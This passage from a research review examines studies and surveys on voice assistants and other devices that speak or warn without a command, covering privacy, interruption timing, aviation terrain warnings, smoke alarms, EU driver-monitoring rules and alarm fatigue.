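Susak and colleagues suggest that the fixed level matched the drivers' expectations from the start. But the questionnaire put 14 drivers at level 3 and five at level 2, so nobody's fixed level was extreme, while the program tried the whole range. Drivers may have rated the fixed level higher only because they disliked the extremes. Even so, when the program could vary the level, the best-rated combinations included every level from 0 to 4, with an average of about 2.5. Setting every car to that average would suit some drivers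 badly.

The improvement over time is even harder to interpret. Drivers find a route less demanding when they know it well, whatever the assistant does, and the researchers did not include drives with random settings to measure this effect. They acknowledge that participants may also have expected the assistant to get better. Since the session took 60 to 75 minutes, each of the 28 drives can have lasted only two or three minutes. The study collected opinions about the assistant but did not measure how safely people drove.

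The interviews show why drivers might disagree about level 2. One driver wanted to be asked because they might prefer to stop right outside the building. Another thought that a question requiring an answer could be dangerous because it takes attention from the road, but didn't want the car to choose a paid parking space without checking, since free street parking might be worth the trouble. At level 3 the driver needs to speak only to object, but might miss the chance while busy with a roundabout.

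Susak and colleagues also summarize two earlier experiments on real roads, in which a person secretly acted as the assistant. In one, drivers described their reactions to 2,734 interruptions. They were more stressed and less available before junctions and roundabouts than on straight roads in light traffic. In the other, drivers accepted 95% of offers to reroute them to parking, and they tended to respond faster to offers about the trip than to unrelated ones, such as scheduling a work appointment. The simulator study used parking because of these results, so it tested a remark that drivers were already likely to welcome.

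### In the home

The longest experiment, reported in *Understanding User Perceptions of Proactive Smart Speakers* (2021), lasted three weeks and had 13 participants. A modified Google Home speaker started conversations with them, essentially short surveys to find out when they could be disturbed. A machine learning model predicted with 71.6% accuracy whether a person would respond. Participants' boredom and mood were also related to how available they said they were.

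It's hard to judge the 71.6% figure without knowing how often people responded. If they answered 70% of the time, a program that always predicted an answer would score 70%. People may also respond to a remark they don't welcome. The speaker was asking for information and had little to offer in return. The trial therefore helps set the threshold by giving some information about when people tolerate an interruption, but almost none about how much they gain from one.

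According to a later summary of what appears to be the same trial, the speaker started conversations directly, after playing a short sound, or by asking whether the person was available and continuing only if they said yes. Most participants preferred the question, which lets people refuse before they have to listen to the rest.

Amazon has tested its new assistant, Alexa+, with a much larger group of people. The company has said that some early testers found that it talked too much or interrupted at the wrong time. The complaint rate can't be calculated without the number of testers and complaints. This is Amazon's account of its own product, but the company had little reason to invent the complaints, and they are what one would expect if laboratory results didn't fully carry over to daily life. Some complaints may be about long answers to questions rather than unprompted speech, and requiring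 a command before the assistant speaks wouldn't prevent those.

### When a remark is welcome

Whether a remark is relevant to what the user is doing seems to matter at least as much as whether the user is free, except when the activity demands full attention, as at a roundabout. Researchers have often looked for idle moments, such as when someone has just come home, on the assumption that people mind interruptions least when they aren't busy. But the stand-ins in the studio apartment made more than a third of their unprompted remarks in the middle of the user's main activity, and only 9% when the user was idle. They read out the next step of a recipe to someone cooking, or offered to repeat part of a song for someone practicing it on the guitar. The drivers on real roads also preferred remarks about what they were doing.

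How precise the timing has to be also depends on the activity. In a conversation, a name can still be useful if it arrives one sentence late, but a driver needs to hear about a turn before reaching the junction. In written test dialogues, about a quarter of the times the small whispering model would have spoken, the script had no whisper at that turn. When the researchers also counted whispers one turn early or late as correct, that share fell to between 6% and 10%. Another AI model had written the scripts, so they are only a rough guide to when real people want help.

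Some relevant remarks require more sensing than others. A navigation system needs only the car's position and the destination the driver entered to speak at a suitable moment, so it can do without a microphone. The whispering assistant has to transcribe everything everyone says, and the stand-ins needed four cameras and a microphone. Even if people in an experiment liked a remark, they might not accept the sensing it required, particularly if they tried the assistant in an apartment where they didn't live.

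### Short remarks and easy refusals

The assistant's whispers averaged 1.83 words. When participants rated the number of whispers from −2 (too many) to +2 (too few), the average was 0.27, so if anything they wanted slightly more. GPT-4o's voice mode was supposed to be equally brief, but its users still had to say a whole question aloud first. The length of the entire exchange, including the request and any confirmation, determines how much it disturbs a conversation. This is also why people disliked the constant permission boxes, even though each took only one word to answer.

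Users in the studio apartment found it easy to refuse a suggestion because they could stay silent and felt no need to be polite to a machine. The stand-ins then dropped the suggestion or tried another. One stand-in grew worried after several rejections and stopped recommending films, but the user would have been happy to continue because she thought she was teaching the assistant her taste. A real assistant would have the same trouble telling whether a refusal meant "not this one", "not now" or "stop". The researchers recommend that it ask, but asking too often would recreate the problem with the permission boxes.

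Some designs also treat silence as consent. At level 3 in the simulator, the car changes the parking destination unless the driver objects. That is convenient if the driver is busy and the change is trivial, but a driver who didn't hear the announcement hasn't agreed to the change. Participants in the other experiments wanted more say over actions than over suggestions. Those in the permission study worried far more about the assistant buying something or messaging a friend than about their data, and the users in the apartment wanted to approve even a change of volume. People seem more willing to accept unrequested offers than unrequested actions, and treating silence as a no suits both.

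### Does an assistant that speaks first take control away?

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (Xie and Qi, 2026), a text-based experiment, addressed this question more directly than any of the spoken experiments. It studied people who are bored with their social media feeds but don't know what to search for. Xie and Qi, who both work at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, compared an ordinary feed, a search box, a chatbot that the user had to start, and an assistant that offered help first. The experiment had 28 participants.

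In the last version, a small button appeared after a person had scrolled through about 20 posts. Tapping it opened a chat in which the assistant described the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and offered a few directions to click on. People using it explored an average of 7.4 categories of content, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start the chat themselves. The typical user typed nothing, compared with 73 characters for the typical user of the other chatbot.

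The two groups' ratings of how much control they felt did not differ reliably (p = .51). If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. This doesn't prove that the two versions felt equally controllable, because an experiment with 28 people can easily miss a moderate difference.

The assistant also took less initiative than the label "AI-initiated" suggests, because it said nothing until the user tapped the button. The result supports showing that help is available and letting the person ask for it with one tap. In an earlier round of interviews, nine of 12 people preferred an assistant that offered observations after several minutes of browsing. Participants saw little point in one that waited for them to ask, and one said that comments after every refresh felt like having someone look over her shoulder.

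Few of these experiments had a group that received the same help only on request, which is the comparison a command rule needs.

| Experiment | Participants | Who or what chose the moment | Comparison with help on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whispered help | 15 | Software | GPT-4o, typed or spoken |
| Permission requests | 46 | A researcher | None |
| Studio apartment | 12, of whom 6 were users | Other participants | None |
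| Driving simulator | 19 | Software | None |
| Google Home trial | 13 | Software | None |
| Content feed (text) | 28 | Software | A chat that the user starts |

Two experiments compared an assistant that offered help first with one that waited for people to put a question into words, and both favored the one that offered help first. Neither tested a command as easy as pressing a "help me now" button, so the results don't show how much people would lose under a rule that let an assistant follow along during a task but speak only after a button press.

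The Google Home trial was the only one long enough for the novelty to fade, and it didn't offer help that people might come to miss. A more informative experiment would give households the same assistant for several months, in one version that speaks first and another that waits for a button press. The researchers would count how often people turned each version off and collect ratings from everyone at home. None of these experiments measured how people reacted when they had to hear an assistant they weren't using.

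## What users and bystanders say they want

Few people have lived with an assistant that listens all day or starts conversations, so researchers have also described such assistants to people and asked what they would accept. When Tabassum and colleagues ran their survey in January 2019, no company sold an always-listening assistant, so respondents had to imagine one.

### Letting an assistant use what it heard

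The survey covered 178 American adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each listened to about two minutes of a real conversation that linguists had recorded, on a subject such as health, shopping or a relationship. They imagined that they were one of the speakers and that an always-listening assistant was recording the conversation. They then proposed at least three services the assistant could offer based on what it heard, such as suggesting a restaurant. For each service, they decided whether the assistant could use all, part or none of the recording.

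Respondents refused any use of the recording for 47% of the 517 services, allowed use of part of it for 25% and all of it for 28%. They had thought of these services themselves and rated 77% of them slightly or very useful, so they often turned down help they expected to be at least slightly useful. About 30% of people refused every time, 39% agreed every time, and the rest decided case by case.

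People found 77% of the services useful but were uncomfortable with sharing the recording 53% of the time, so advocates and opponents of always-listening assistants could cite answers to different questions to support their case. Because people were uncomfortable more often than they refused, they must have allowed at least 5% of the services despite their discomfort.

How comfortable people were with a service, and how useful they found it, predicted their decision better than how sensitive they thought the conversation was. With these three factors held constant, people who owned a smart speaker had about twice the odds of giving a more permissive answer.

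People might be more protective of their own words than of strangers' words on a recording. Respondents were also paid a dollar for about ten minutes' work on a website, so they may have been more willing than most people to trade information for a small benefit.

### Remarks people welcome

The 2019 survey was mainly about unprompted sensing, while *May I Interrupt?* (Reicherts, Zargham and colleagues, 2021) studied unprompted speech. Its 47 participants, 72% of them under 35, came from mailing lists, social networks and word of mouth. Each saw eight comic strips in which a smart speaker called Jay spoke up at home without being asked, and rated each strip from 1 to 5. The table gives the average overall impression for six of the strips. The middle column, which is not from the survey, shows what a real assistant would probably have to sense to make the remark.

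| What Jay does | What it would need to sense | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|
| Reminds a user who keeps snoozing her alarm about a meeting | Her alarm and calendar | 3.89 |
| Offers help with new headphones when a friend is too busy | A request made to the friend | 3.77 |
| Proposes a garage appointment for a tire change | The calendar | 3.62 |
| Offers to book a doctor for an elderly user with a cough | The sound of the cough | 3.51 |
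| Settles a disagreement by quoting what two people said earlier | A record of their conversations | 2.53 |
| Gives the answer during a quiz night before anyone can guess | The conversation | 1.79 |

The two remarks that people liked least required following conversations, and two of the four they liked best didn't need a microphone. But people may not have been judging the sensing, because the unpopular remarks also intruded on what several people were doing together, and respondents generally preferred the strips in which the user was alone. Although Jay had overheard a request meant for someone else, people liked the headphone offer, probably because the friend couldn't help.

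Across all eight strips, respondents gave an average rating of 3.73 for usefulness but only 2.94 for appropriateness. Their overall impression correlated much more strongly with appropriateness (0.93) than with usefulness (0.52), though the first correlation is less informative if they treated "appropriate" and "positive overall" as nearly the same question. Still, a designer who calculates the interruption threshold from usefulness alone would probably let the assistant speak too often.

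People also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. Almost every strip received the lowest rating from at least one person and the highest from another. They disagreed most about Jay suggesting that a user stop watching a television series earlier than the night before.

Support for unprompted speech is strongest in emergencies. *Proactive behavior in voice assistants* (Bérubé, Nißen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 studies of how people reacted to voice assistants that speak first, and found clear benefits only in safety-critical and emergency situations, with mixed results elsewhere. Only seven of the studies compared these assistants with ones that waited for a command, so the review shows more about what people like than about what they would lose if a device had to wait.

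Reminders are the most popular everyday use. In the open comments on the comic strips, 20 of the 47 respondents said they would benefit from reminders, although one worried about becoming lazy and forgetful. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that people may like reminders partly because they already get them from their phones. If so, people could come to accept other kinds of remarks with familiarity, and surveys about unfamiliar devices would underestimate future acceptance.

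People are less comfortable with suggestions about what to buy or where to go. Recommendations made up 41% of the services that Tabassum's respondents proposed, but respondents were uncomfortable sharing the recording for them 62% of the time. The researchers think people may compare recommendations to advertisements, which are often unwanted, especially from smart speakers. This is only weak evidence about advertising, because respondents were judging services they had proposed themselves, and nobody had paid for the recommendations. After the researchers controlled for factors such as usefulness and the topic of conversation, people weren't reliably less comfortable with recommendations than with general information.

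People were significantly less comfortable with an assistant that made appointments or reservations than with one that gave general information. They rated purchases as more useful than information but were, if anything, less comfortable with them. This fits the experiments, in which people accepted unrequested offers more readily than unrequested actions.

### The proactivity dilemma

Interviews with 15 people explored what would make an assistant's unpopular remarks acceptable, which a survey rating doesn't show. *Expanding Speech Interaction for Domestic Activities* (Zargham, 2024), a University of Bremen dissertation, describes the interviews, which were first published in 2022. The participants ranked nine comic strips, seven of them adapted from the earlier survey, by how useful, appropriate and invasive the assistant's behavior was. They then imagined what would happen next and suggested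 improvements to the worst ones.

Most participants had mixed feelings, describing an assistant that speaks first as "a double-edged sword". In the interviews, people repeatedly found a remark helpful but also too intrusive, a pattern the researchers call the "proactivity dilemma". Participants were more forgiving when the matter was urgent, and put urgency ahead of privacy when someone's health was at risk. In one strip, the assistant detected a fire, called the fire brigade and alerted the household.

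Susak and colleagues, who built the driving simulator, describe a related dilemma in which people object to the monitoring that good timing requires. Participants in the interviews thought that whether the assistant should speak depended on who was in the room, how they were related, and how serious or intimate their conversation was. A machine can hardly judge whether a conversation is intimate without following it. Yet concern about privacy was the participants' main reason for hesitating to adopt such an assistant, and they worried that companies would misuse their data.

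Promising to process data on the device doesn't necessarily remove privacy concerns. Reicherts and colleagues told survey respondents that Jay protected their data this way, but 12 of the 47 still raised doubts about privacy in their comments. This is the source of the often-repeated finding that more than a quarter of people have privacy concerns about assistants that speak first. The figure is probably too low, because respondents were answering an open question about what they liked and disliked, and some who cared about privacy may have written about something else. A direct question would probably have produced a higher figure, but it might also have prompted concerns that respondents didn't already have.

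Some of what the interview participants wanted would ease the dilemma. They asked to choose in advance when the assistant could speak unprompted and about what, which would not require it to listen. In most situations they also wanted it to ask before saying anything. Zargham proposes that for non-urgent matters the assistant should first signal that it has something to say, then name the topic once the user agrees, and continue only if the user agrees again. Done aloud, this would add two exchanges before a reminder. Participants found spoken cues the most distracting and subtle visual ones the least, so a light would be a better first signal for anyone who can see it.

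Asking permission doesn't help with remarks that no one wants from a machine. Participants were annoyed when the assistant answered a question meant for another person, unless that person didn't know the answer. Outside emergencies, they wanted people to have a chance to sort things out themselves first. Some felt patronized by advice about healthier habits. These objections are about the machine's role in the home, and better timing wouldn't resolve all of them.

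### Owners, other residents and guests

In most of this research, participants imagine themselves as the assistant's user. In the 2019 survey, 42.5% of respondents already owned a smart speaker, and these owners were more comfortable than other respondents with sharing the recordings and more willing to allow it. Reicherts and colleagues found no such difference, but only 12 of their respondents owned a speaker, too few to detect one reliably.

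Tabassum and colleagues cite group discussions with 20 people who had tried voice assistants but chose not to use them regularly. Their reasons were a lack of trust and doubts about who owned the data and how long it would last. In another study they cite, based on interviews with 17 users and non-users, potential privacy violations were one of the main reasons for not having a smart speaker.

Malkin and colleagues cite studies in which privacy concerns were especially common among people living with smart-home devices that someone else in the household managed. The interviews in Zargham's dissertation suggest that people also worry about others at home hearing too much. In another 15 interviews, about customizing home assistants, every participant worried that an assistant might reveal personal information in front of others. They wanted it to recognize who was present and respond accordingly,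 but that would require identifying guests as well as residents.

Most of what is known about guests' views comes from their hosts. In a survey of 116 smart-speaker owners, also cited by Tabassum and colleagues, owners were uncomfortable with companies keeping recordings permanently, especially recordings of children and guests. But owners can't speak for their guests. The 2019 survey came closer to guests' own views by having respondents imagine themselves in a recorded conversation, but it offered them a service in return and let each of them decide alone about a recording that included at least one other person. Only two of the 21 studies that Bérubé and colleagues reviewed had an assistant that took account of who was present.

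These surveys included nobody in the position of the café customers whose conversations Cox's watch summarized. A survey could describe that situation, in which the respondent gets no benefit from the device, and ask whether the wearer should have needed permission. The answers would probably be less favorable than those of owners, who do benefit.

The surveys are also weak evidence about older people. Neither found that age affected the answers, but the 2019 respondents were 32 on average, and the oldest was 66. Only six people in the 2021 survey were 55 or older. The responses to the comic strip about the elderly user with the cough therefore mainly show what younger adults think would be good for her.

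Disabled people's views are also hard to find in these results. Tabassum and colleagues compared answers by age, gender and education, but not by disability. Bérubé and colleagues cite research in which voice assistants made technology more accessible to people with motor or visual impairments. Someone who can't read a screen might rate a spoken reminder more highly than the average respondent did and still have the same objections to being recorded.

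### Why people object and still buy

By 2019, almost 41% of American adults had access to a smart speaker at home, according to a figure Tabassum and colleagues cite. Yet people say that constant listening bothers them. Two things may explain part of this apparent contradiction. The people who object and the people who buy may be different people, as the studies of non-users suggest. Buyers had also chosen a speaker with a wake word, so they could consistently object to one without it. Neither explains why the 116 owners who disliked permanent storage had kept their speakers.

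One explanation is that many owners don't mind very much. Two-fifths of the 2019 respondents allowed some use of the recording for every service, and in 27.5% of cases people were comfortable sharing a conversation they considered sensitive. Owners' greater willingness also fits this, although they could have become more relaxed after buying the device. But nearly a third of respondents refused every service they had thought of, and many of the others are better described as willing to trade their recordings for a service than as indifferent.

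People may also be resigned to the monitoring, disliking it but believing that they can't do anything about it and might as well have the convenience. Some respondents doubted that Jay would protect their data, and that distrust could lead to resignation. In the study of 17 users and non-users, owners rarely used the privacy controls on their speakers, but the researchers found that the controls didn't suit their needs, which is a simpler explanation than resignation. Some people who distrusted voice assistants had stopped using them instead of resigning themselves to the monitoring. Resignation has the least direct support of the explanations here, and testing it would mean asking owners whether they think their choices make any difference.

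The third explanation is that people don't know how their devices work. Malkin and colleagues list earlier studies that found mistaken beliefs about how long companies keep data, confusion about third-party apps, and incomplete understanding of the risks. They also cite research on phones in which only 17% of users paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. In Zargham's interviews about customization, several smart-speaker owners asked for features their devices already had. Ignorance is the best documented of the three explanations, but it isn't necessarily the whole cause. Better-informed owners might still decide that the device was worth having, and some might learn that it listened less than they had feared.

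Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by telling half of a group of owners exactly what their device stores, then surveying the whole group months later to see who had changed the settings or unplugged it. The information should prompt changes mainly among owners who hadn't known what was stored, rather than those who were indifferent or resigned.

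## Machines that must sense and warn without being asked

Requiring a human command works only if people know when to give it. A pilot flying toward a mountain in cloud may believe the aircraft is on course, and a driver who has just fallen asleep can't press a button. Engineers have built warning systems for such situations for decades, and some of these systems have been in use long enough to have a track record.

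### Terrain warnings

Crews sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have lost track of where they are, which the aviation industry calls controlled flight into terrain. US airlines have had to carry a ground proximity warning system since 1974 (Potter, 2006, *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*), but the early systems couldn't look ahead. In the 1990s, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, Honeywell developed a version that compares the aircraft's position with a nearly worldwide database of terrain and obstacles. If the aircraft is heading for a mountainside, a recorded voice in the cockpit calls out a phrase such as "terrain" or "pull up". The pilots' association AOPA thinks crews find these warnings easier to believe than the old ones, partly because many cockpits also show the terrain on a map.

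SKYbrary's *TAWS* (2006), a copy of Potter's report, explains how the system became mandatory. After a crash that killed 159 people, US accident investigators urged the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to examine the new technology. The FAA commissioned two studies, which concluded that the system could have prevented 95% to 100% of the accidents they analyzed. It issued a rule requiring the system in March 2000. But such studies estimate whether a warning would have prevented past crashes, so they have to assume that the crew would have reacted correctly.

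The later accident record is better evidence. NBAA (2026), the American trade association for business aviation, credits the technology with a 98% reduction in these accidents among airlines over the past two decades. Navigation and pilot training also improved in those years, so the warnings probably don't account for the whole reduction. *Did Technology Improve Safety?* finds that the accidents became more common as aviation grew and that the situation improved once commercial aircraft had to carry the warnings. Most of the accidents have involved general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying and was only partly subject to the requirement. The comparison is rough because small private planes differ from airliners in many other ways, but it makes it harder to attribute the whole improvement to general progress.

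The warnings also work only if crews obey them. NBAA counts 38 turbojet and turboprop aircraft in accidents from 2017 to 2025, with 114 deaths. It is now surveying pilots about what affects whether they follow the alerts.

A terrain warning system that waited to be asked would not help a crew that feels sure of its position. The system needs no microphone or camera, though, because it senses where the aircraft is and does not monitor the people inside. Its record is therefore strong evidence for allowing unprompted speech in an emergency, but not for letting machines listen to conversations.

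### Smoke, carbon monoxide and falls

The share of American homes with a smoke alarm rose from 22% in 1977 to 96% by 2010, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*. A chart in Messerschmidt's *Fire Safety in the US since 1980* compares deaths in reported home fires between 2014 and 2018.

| Protection in the home | Deaths per 1,000 reported fires |
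|---|---|
| No smoke alarm or sprinkler | 12.0 |
| Battery alarm, no sprinkler | 7.8 |
| Any alarm, no sprinkler | 5.9 |
| Hardwired alarm and sprinkler | 1.1 |

Alarms weren't assigned to homes at random, so homes without one may be older or poorer, or have more smokers, which would exaggerate the alarm's benefit. Counting only reported fires could understate the benefit. If an alarm lets people put out a burning pan without the fire service, that fire isn't counted, and the reported fires in homes with alarms tend to be the more serious ones. Reported home fires fell from 724,000 in 1977 to 357,000 in 2017, and the NFPA notes that the sharp drop in the 1980s came as alarms spread.

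Campus Safety's *Cut Your Risk of Dying in a Home Fire* (2024) reports that working smoke alarms cut the risk of dying in a home fire by 60%, but that 61% of households test theirs less often than the NFPA recommends. Any device that acts without a command can fail unnoticed. A dead smoke alarm is as quiet as a working one on an ordinary day, whereas someone who asks a speaker for the weather learns immediately if it is broken.

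The case for carbon monoxide alarms is simpler. The gas has no color or smell, and it makes people drowsy and confused before it kills them. Someone would have to suspect a leak before asking about it, and the poisoning makes that harder. The fire statistics don't measure how many lives these alarms save.

Fall detection in smartwatches is a harder case because the watch may act as well as warn. A typical watch uses motion sensors to detect a hard impact followed by stillness, then alerts the wearer and calls for help if she doesn't respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older woman has two hard falls a year, her watch detects 90% of them, and it mistakes some other movement for a fall once every 100 days. She gets 1.8 correct alerts a year and about 3.7 false ones, so about two-thirds of the alerts are wrong. If she cancels 19 out of 20 false alerts, the watch makes a needless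 call only once every five or six years.

If the wearer doesn't respond after a fall, the watch calls for help, because she may be unconscious and requiring an answer could leave her without help. A talking assistant should instead treat silence as a refusal.

This calculation doesn't show whether the wearer recovers better. A watch can only shorten the time she spends on the floor, not prevent the fall. Engineers often test fall detectors on young volunteers who fall onto mats, and those falls are a poor guide to how a frail person falls in her kitchen. A trial that gave the detector to some people and not others, then measured how long they waited for help and how well they recovered, would be much more convincing.

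### Hearing and seeing on someone's behalf

A deaf person who asked her phone every ten minutes whether an alarm was sounding would ask 96 times in a 16-hour day and still learn of a fire five minutes late on average. She couldn't ask at all while asleep. Sound recognition like the Apple Watch's avoids this by listening all the time.

Alarms with flashing lights or a vibrating pad under the mattress can detect smoke directly and need no microphone. They are the better choice for a fire in the user's own bedroom, but they can't detect a siren in the street or a knock on a hotel room door.

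Scene description for blind people is more complicated, because some of it works well on command. Someone who wants to know what is in a can or on a menu can point the camera and ask. Asking on command did not work when Laura was searching for the stain on her blanket, because she needed directions while her hand was moving.

Delay matters even more outdoors. Asking GPT-4o aloud took people almost 12 seconds in the whispering experiment. That was a different task, but a pedestrian walking at 1.3 meters per second would cover about 15 meters in that time. She also might not think to ask about a hazard such as an open cellar door.

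Warning her about the cellar door is a narrow job, like warning a pilot about a mountain. Describing the street as she walks is a broader one, because software has to choose which of many things to mention. Constant speech could also drown out the traffic noise she uses to cross the road, so vibration may be better for urgent warnings, with speech for the answers she requests. A camera that can find a cellar door also picks up the faces of everyone she passes, but it doesn't have to identify them or store their pictures to work.

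### What European law requires of new cars

New cars in the European Union must now sense danger and warn drivers without being asked. *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires several safety systems, including one that warns drowsy drivers and another that warns distracted ones. The drowsiness warning has applied to new vehicle types since July 6, 2022, and to all new vehicles since July 7, 2024, except those that can't exceed 70 km/h. The distraction warning has applied to new types of cars and vans since July 2024, according to The Brake Report, and to all new cars and vans since July 7, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). In March 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards also adopted a version of the distraction rule (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

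Drowsiness detection under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) relies mainly on how the car moves. Sleepy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and they wander within their lane. The car must warn a driver who reaches level 8 ("sleepy, some effort to keep awake") on a nine-point sleepiness scale, and may warn at level 7.

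Distraction detection tracks the driver's eyes, usually with an infrared camera. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), sent to the Council that July, require a warning when the driver looks well below the road for too long, for example at their lap or the central screen. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn the driver after 3.5 seconds, and between 20 and 50 km/h, after 6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 50 meters in 3.5 seconds. The rules don't require a warning when the driver stares out of a side window.

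The driver-facing camera is the most contentious part of the package, according to The Next Web's *Every new EU car now needs a camera that watches the driver*. The regulation addresses the objection by limiting how the systems handle data. Neither system may continuously record or retain data beyond what it needs for its purpose, third parties may never have access to the data, and each system must delete it immediately after processing. The distraction system may use a camera but may not identify the person in front of it.

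These limits are stricter than anything Apple or Amazon promises for its wearables, and they are set by law rather than company policy, but compliance is still hard to check. The drowsiness rules require manufacturers to document, among other things, the sensor inputs, the warning threshold and each test participant's results for the approval authority, but they do not require proof that the car deletes the data.

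Lawmakers also treated warning and sensing separately. A driver can silence the drowsiness warnings but can't switch off the monitoring. For distraction, the manufacturer chooses whether the driver can turn off the warnings, the system or both. Whatever the driver turns off comes back on at the next start. Drivers must also be able to easily silence the sounds of emergency braking and lane-keeping systems without losing the systems' other functions.

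The regulation does require one system, the event data recorder, to keep data. It stores the speed, braking and other details of the moments around a crash, and drivers can't turn it off. It may not store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and authorities may use the data only for accident research and analysis.

### Whether the warnings work

*European NCAP Program Developments to Address Driver Distraction, Drowsiness and Sudden Sickness* cites data from Europe and Australia in which drowsiness played a part in about 25% of crashes. So even a mediocre detector might prevent many deaths, and the EU's test for drowsiness warnings allows for a mediocre one. Its main measure is sensitivity:

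sensitivity = drowsy episodes with a warning / all drowsy episodes

A manufacturer tests at least ten people, calculates the system's sensitivity for each person and averages the results. The system passes if the average is above 40%, or 35% in tests on an open road, so it can pass while missing more than half of the episodes. A manufacturer can instead show that sensitivity would be above 20% for about 95% of participants. The Commission prefers this option because it protects more drivers. The Commission attributes the low thresholds to the "relative immaturity of existing technologies".

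False alarms don't affect the sensitivity score, so a system that warned every driver constantly would score 100%. The rules also require manufacturers to avoid or minimize errors under real driving conditions, which should rule out such a system, but they set no maximum number of false alarms.

Trials of other drowsiness systems suggest that warnings can help. The Australian motoring organization NRMA describes a randomized trial in which fleet drivers drove with the alarm on or off. The Optalert alarm reduced critical drowsiness events by more than 50% and harsh braking by a similar amount. Turning on the cars' own lane departure warnings made no difference to either. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that in an American field test covering 2.4 million miles and 48,000 hours of truck driving, drivers with an early prototype were less drowsy than those without one, and drivers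 who liked it tended to benefit more. Perhaps drivers who trust the warning respond to it, or perhaps people come to like a device that has helped them.

All these results concern drowsiness or braking rather than crashes, which are rare enough that a trial needs far more drivers to detect a difference. The Brake Report cites a Commission estimate that the EU's whole package of measures could prevent more than 25,000 deaths by 2038, but this is a forecast, and it includes automatic braking and other features that don't rely on warning anyone.

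The limits on data may also make these systems less effective. In *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets*, Lenné and Fitzharris (2016) followed 49 trucks from three South African companies for five months. Staff at a monitoring center checked each suspected microsleep or long eyelid closure as it happened. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) describes a commercial service of this kind, which alerts both the driver and a manager, and claims that telling the manager significantly reduces fatigue events. Seeing Machines sells the service, so it has an interest in the claim, but the claim is plausible because a manager, unlike a chime, can order a tired driver to stop. The EU's mandatory systems couldn't notify a manager because no third party may receive the data. Truck drivers would have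 to decide whether the extra safety is worth having an employer know every time their eyes close for too long.

### When people stop responding

The kitchen-fire example, with B at 10,000 points and C at 2, put the interruption threshold at about one in 5,000. That assumed people respond to every warning. If they respond only to a share r of them, the expected gain from a warning becomes

p × r × B − (1 − p) × C

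If people respond in proportion to how often the warnings are right, so that r equals p, the threshold is about one in 70 with the same numbers. A designer who sets it at one in 5,000, without expecting false warnings to make people respond less, would make the alarm far too sensitive.

Hospitals are the best-known example of alarm fatigue. Bedside monitors sound when a reading crosses a limit, but also when a patient rolls over or a sensor comes loose. Hospitals would rather have a false alarm than miss a dying patient, and as a result many alarms require no treatment. Nurses who hear them throughout a shift may respond more slowly or turn down the volume, and then miss an alarm for a patient who needs help.

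Each of those monitors does a narrow job with a few simple sounds, but the combined number of sounds causes trouble. Homes could develop the same problem even if the doorbell, the oven, the car and three speakers each stayed within a reasonable limit. Ten devices limited to three unprompted remarks a day each could still make 30.

Similar problems occur in vehicles. The National Academies' *Commercial Motor Vehicle Driver Fatigue, Long-Term Health, and Highway Safety* (2016) warns that telling alert drivers they are tired may annoy them, reduce their trust and make them less likely to heed later warnings. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 53% of more than 500 truck drivers found frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. Lack of training may explain some of this, since 32% had received no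 instruction in using the systems.

Estimates of how many drivers switch off their systems vary widely. The British consumer organization Which? surveyed 1,561 car owners in January 2025, and Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle* reports a survey by a road safety charity. The table shows the percentage who had switched off each feature.

| Feature | Which? | Brake | German truck drivers (ETSC) |
|---|---|---|---|
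| Speed assistance | 46% | 10.9% | 16% |
| Lane keeping | 42% | 10.3% | 56% |
| Emergency braking | 34% | 5.7% | 5% |
| Drowsiness or attention warning | 32% | 7.4% | – |

Which?'s figures include people who switch a feature off only some of the time. Brake's lower figures may include drivers whose cars didn't have the feature, since its questionnaire also asked how people would feel about using these features if they had them. Carscoops reports another British survey, commissioned by a car dealership in summer 2026, in which 21.3% disabled automatic emergency braking outright. None of these figures measures how many drivers would have avoided a crash with the system on.

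The complaints are more consistent than the percentages. Drivers told Which? that they found lane keeping dangerous, annoying or distracting. One 75-year-old woman's car gave the speed limit in a 30 mph zone as 80. In most modern cars the driver can turn lane keeping off, but it comes back on at the next start. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* explains that this satisfies regulators and keeps the car's safety rating high. The reset protects drivers who turned a system off once and forgot, but a driver whose car misreads every second sign has to turn the system off every morning.

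Euro NCAP, which publishes European crash-test ratings, awards points for the presence of some of these features. Which? reports that from January 2026 Euro NCAP is adding real-world driving to its tests and taking driver-friendliness into account. The Commission must assess by July 7, 2027 whether the required systems work as intended, including how often speed assistance makes errors on real roads.

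### Could a general-purpose assistant meet the same conditions?

The warning systems that people have accepted most readily have a narrow purpose, a fixed set of messages and little or no stored data about anyone. Their success rates have also been measured, though false alarms have received less attention. A general-purpose assistant would have difficulty meeting each of these four conditions.

A narrow purpose limits what a machine needs to sense. A terrain warning system needs the aircraft's position, and a smoke alarm needs a sample of the air. An assistant that may help with anything has a reason to sense everything, because any remark might be relevant. Its owner also can't judge in advance what she is permitting, as she can with a smoke alarm, because help with anything could include advice about her marriage.

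The EU's rules for cars require any spoken alert to use the same vocabulary as the text on the display and to last long enough for the driver to understand it. A language model writes new sentences each time, so it can make errors that nobody has tested for. Developers could restrict it to a list of approved messages. It might still choose the wrong one, but it couldn't invent a road closure. The restriction would also rule out some of the help that makes such an assistant attractive, such as whispering the name of a user's old colleague.

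Storing nothing would be harder. The whispering assistant needed a record of its earlier whispers to avoid repeating itself, though a log that the device deletes after an hour might be enough. Learning what an owner finds annoying takes weeks of records, and remembering what she promised a friend requires storing part of their conversation without the friend's consent.

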